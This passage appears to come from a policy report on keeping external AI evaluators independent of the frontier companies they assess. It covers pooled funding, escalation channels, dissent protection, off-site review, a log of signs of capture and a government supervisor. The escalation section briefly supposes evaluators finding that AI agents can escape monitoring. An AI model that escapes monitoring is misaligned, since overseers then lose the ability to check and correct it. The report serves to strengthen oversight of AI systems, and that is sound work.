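Pooled funding makes an evaluator less dependent on pleasing one client. It has the best evidence of any remedy here, from the randomised experiment in Gujarat, though that evidence mainly shows that it works against deliberate false reporting.

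AI evaluators currently follow different rules on payment. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, so it needs donors. Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a market rate, on the grounds that evaluators deserve fair pay. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo's policy makes it easier to build a lasting profession, but it leaves the company as the client.

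A compulsory levy on frontier companies could fund both organisations and buy the computing power they need. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $500,000 each, the 23 evaluators in the earlier example would cost $11.5 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its partnership with Accenture.

A third party could choose evaluators from a short list of qualified teams. Choosing them at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would not suit such specialised work. The company could object to a choice only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or a security risk. A separate trustee or a government agency would suit the third-party role better than the AI Evaluator Forum, which would be assigning work to its own members.

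Since a pool can't secure access, the agreement should guarantee access for a full term and require the company to publish its reason if it ends the arrangement early.

### Escalation and dissent protection

An escalation channel helps an evaluator who sees a danger but can't get anyone to act. The evidence for it comes mainly from past failures, such as Columbia and Southwest, rather than from measured results. At an AI company, it would require little beyond some managers' time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

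Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If the response is inadequate, they recommend taking serious concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would also have the worst cases go to a government body, but think this may be hard to arrange while evaluation remains voluntary.

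Because the systems change quickly, the agreement should also set deadlines. An evaluator who reports that agents can escape monitoring shouldn't have to wait for the next quarterly meeting. The company could have two working days to answer an urgent concern in writing. After that, the evaluator could go to the board without permission.

Dissent protection is meant to help supervisors resist pressure to agree. Surveys show that fear of reprisal is common among nuclear regulators' staff, but nobody seems to have measured how many bad decisions formal dissent prevents. Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a team of six, because colleagues could often guess who had objected. The contract should therefore forbid both the company and the evaluator's employer from punishing her for dissenting, and guarantee her place on the assessment until its planned end.

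Each evaluator should record a rating of each finding before the team discusses it, and the report should include any serious disagreement. This would add almost no work.

### Off-site review

Off-site review is the remedy aimed most directly at cognitive capture, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments on accountability and dissent and from larger inspection teams on oil platforms. Charnock and colleagues suggest regular review by staff who don't work at the developer, particularly if there are too few evaluators to rotate.

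Some of these reviews should be unusually easy in AI. A reviewer can rerun a test on an old model if the company has kept the model, the monitoring software and their settings, whereas she can't recreate the state a reactor lid was in two years ago. Companies could keep these materials for at least six months after each important finding.

The review work would be manageable. If a team made 40 findings a quarter and a reviewer re-examined eight chosen at random, spending two days on each, the review would take 16 working days, or about a quarter of one person's time. Finding suitable reviewers from outside AI would be harder, and they would also need a specialist to explain the technical details.

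| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost in AI | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Growing familiarity with one company | Moderate, but mostly from visiting inspectors | More evaluators and time to learn | Staggered two-year terms with a break before a competitor |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job at the company | Good on the temptation, weak on the cure | Harder recruitment | One or two years, for the assessed company only |
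| Pooled funding and third-party assignment | Dependence on a client | Strong against false reporting, indirect for sincere bias | Companies' consent, or a law | Compulsory levy and an outside body that chooses from qualified teams |
| Escalation channel | Managers who ignore a known danger | Mainly case histories | Little beyond managers' time | Named safety officer, then the board, with short deadlines |
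| Dissent protection | Fear and pressure to agree | Surveys and case histories | Little anonymity in a small team | Separate ratings before discussion and protection from both organisations |
| Off-site review | Biased interpretation of evidence | Indirect | Secrecy and too few unlike-minded experts | Random re-examination using saved versions and test logs |

### Signs of capture to record

Evaluators could start keeping better records without waiting for a levy or a new law. When a company comments on a draft, they should keep the draft it saw and note what they changed, who asked for the change and what new evidence came with the request. METR set a useful precedent by publishing both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

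A company will mostly point out errors that make it look bad, so even an independent evaluator will probably make most of her changes in its favour. Counting the findings she softened without new evidence is more revealing than counting all the changes that favoured the company. If she softened 20 findings after the company's comments and had a new document or test result for 17 of them, someone off site should recheck the other three.

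Several other signs would be worth recording:

- An evaluator lowered a risk rating without a new test.
- The team dropped a planned test, or left part of the system untested for six months.
- A conclusion rested only on what employees had said.
- Someone decided not to request access because she expected a refusal.
- A report left out a near miss because it had caused no harm.

The log should also show who framed each question. Apollo Research proposes assessments that try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This makes findings easier to check, but if the company writes all the claims, the evaluators may never look at a danger the company has not thought of. Evaluators should reserve some of their time for their own questions and record whether they used that time.

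None of these signs proves capture, since an evaluator may drop a test to work on a more urgent problem. If managers used the log to grade evaluators, some would write harsher first drafts or refuse reasonable corrections to look independent. Someone off site should keep the log and use it mainly to decide what to test again.

### What a government supervisor could add

A company could agree to nearly all of these measures in a contract, but it could refuse them or decline to renew the contract. A government supervisor with a bank examiner's legal powers would not need the company's consent to choose inspectors or see records. Such a supervisor could have finished the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment.

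Such a supervisor could also require every frontier company to run the same tests and keep the same records, and could then compare the results confidentially. A contractor can do this only if each company separately agrees. The supervisor could read evidence that a company had removed from a public report, fine an evaluator who broke a cooling-off rule, and order a company to stop using a dangerous model during an investigation.

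But a government agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies, probably for less pay. Its leaders could also tell inspectors to raise fewer objections. The agency could limit both problems by having specialists from organisations such as METR do much of the testing under its legal authority, and by letting them publish their own conclusions. The company could not then shut them out, and the public could see if the agency was much more lenient than its specialists.
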